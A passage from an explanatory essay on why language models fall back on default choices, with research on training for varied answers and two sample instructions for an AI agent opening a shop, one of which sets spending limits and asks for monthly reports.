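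This suggests that developers can give a model a strong default and still let users override it. However, the recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, so part of the recovery may be simple transfer between similar tasks. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of real assistants combine many aims. Coding agents still follow a project's conventions over their own defaults, so today's models can evidently still set defaults aside in general, though they could be worse at it for particular choices. An owner can check by asking for a detailed plan for a repair shop and seeing whether the plan drifts back towards gifts.

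Dierking and colleagues also propose that the developer specify how often each view should appear by default, with training that penalizes the model for departing from that mix. In theory, this doesn't affect how the model chooses among replies that express the same view. In two small tests, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target mix. It suits questions where people reasonably disagree, but an owner who will open one shop wants the best concept rather than a representative mix.

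### Varied text and better decisions

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly, and an agent that had always opened gift shops began to match the founders' 50/30/20 split. With the original profits, its mean regret would fall from $25,000 to $17,000. If the profits of the gift shop and the repair shop were swapped, its mean regret would rise from zero to $9,500. Variety would increase by the same amount in both cases, so measuring it can't show whether regret fell or rose.

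In a small example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six trained roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Some of the six fit the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird* does. The four titles listed here all contain "night", which suggests that the model may have replaced one default with another.

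Most of these studies measure variety and a model's rating of quality. Slocum and colleagues also measured success, using math problems with known answers. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning, and drew 128 solutions per problem. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO when scored on the best of the 128 solutions, and matched DPO's result with only 84. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The more varied settings also did worse when the model had only one attempt.

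The worked example follows this pattern. Variety helps when the usual approach fails, there are many attempts, and there is a reliable way to pick the best one. The mathematics tests used an answer key for this, but a shop has none, so an agent there needs another way to choose.

One way to get less conventional choices is to separate generating options from choosing between them. The agent first lists concepts without ranking them. It then collects the same information about each, such as rent, margins and local competitors, and finally compares the concepts against the owner's criteria. *Forty Shades of Blue* suggests a similar division, in which the numbered roles produce candidates and a separate model ranks or combines them.

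The ranking is the weak point, because a model that judges plans by how convincing they sound may rank the familiar one highest, as human raters do. The longer list then makes no difference. Sales from a trial are a better guide because they don't depend on the model's judgment. None of the studies discussed here tested this procedure on an agent that runs a business. The closest evidence comes from the checking procedure in Project Vend, but its effect can't be separated from that of other changes.

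### Two briefs for a shop

An owner can apply several of these remedies in one instruction. A broad brief might read:

> Open a shop at this address and make a profit. You have $100,000.

A more specific brief for the same shop could read:

> Open a shop at this address. Your goal is the highest total profit over the three-year lease, after rent, wages and your own computing costs. You have $100,000. Keep three months' rent in reserve. Before you choose a concept, list ten that differ in who pays and what for, including the most common kind of shop in this area. Use local figures to estimate the yearly profit and the chance of a loss for each, and give your sources. Test the best three at the same time for two weeks, with a stall or advance orders, and spend at most $2,000 on each test. Open the one with the highest expected profit given the results, even if it is the common one. Hire people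 based on a paid task that resembles the job, and tell applicants that you are an AI. Obey the law, honor your agreements and never discuss prices with competitors. Ask me before you sign any contract or spend more than $5,000 at once. Each month, compare sales with your estimates and tell me what you will change. Spend 5% of the stock budget on products we have not sold before. The name and decor are up to you, but check that no shop nearby has the same name.

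The second brief changes how the agent makes many of its decisions, but it leaves the same lawful concepts available because it doesn't tell the agent what to sell.

| Decision | Broad brief | Specific brief |
|---|---|---|
| Period over which profit counts | Default | Three years |
| Which concepts to consider | Default | Mostly default, but ten different ones |
| Which concept to open | Default | Estimates and trials |
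| How to judge applicants | Default | A paid task |
| How to treat applicants and competitors | Default | Stated limits |
| When to try new products | Default | Every month, within a budget |
| Opening hours and layout | Default | Default |
| Name and decor | Default | Default, with a check for duplicates |

An agent with the broad brief may still do its own research, and the facts it finds could replace some of these defaults. But the brief doesn't ensure that the agent will do this research.

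The specific brief could cost the owner almost $10,000, with up to $6,000 for the three tests and about $3,750 for two weeks' rent at the $7,500 a month that Andon Labs pays. If the profits in the three-shop example were accurate, finding the repair shop would repay that within five months. If the gift shop were the best concept, the owner would have spent the money only to confirm the default. Two weeks of sales are also a noisy test, so some failures will look like successes, as in the fourth row of the payoff table.

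The biggest remaining problem is that the list of ten concepts still comes from the model's defaults, and testing can't help the owner find a shop that isn't on it. She can add her own ideas or ask people who live nearby what they have to leave the neighborhood to buy.
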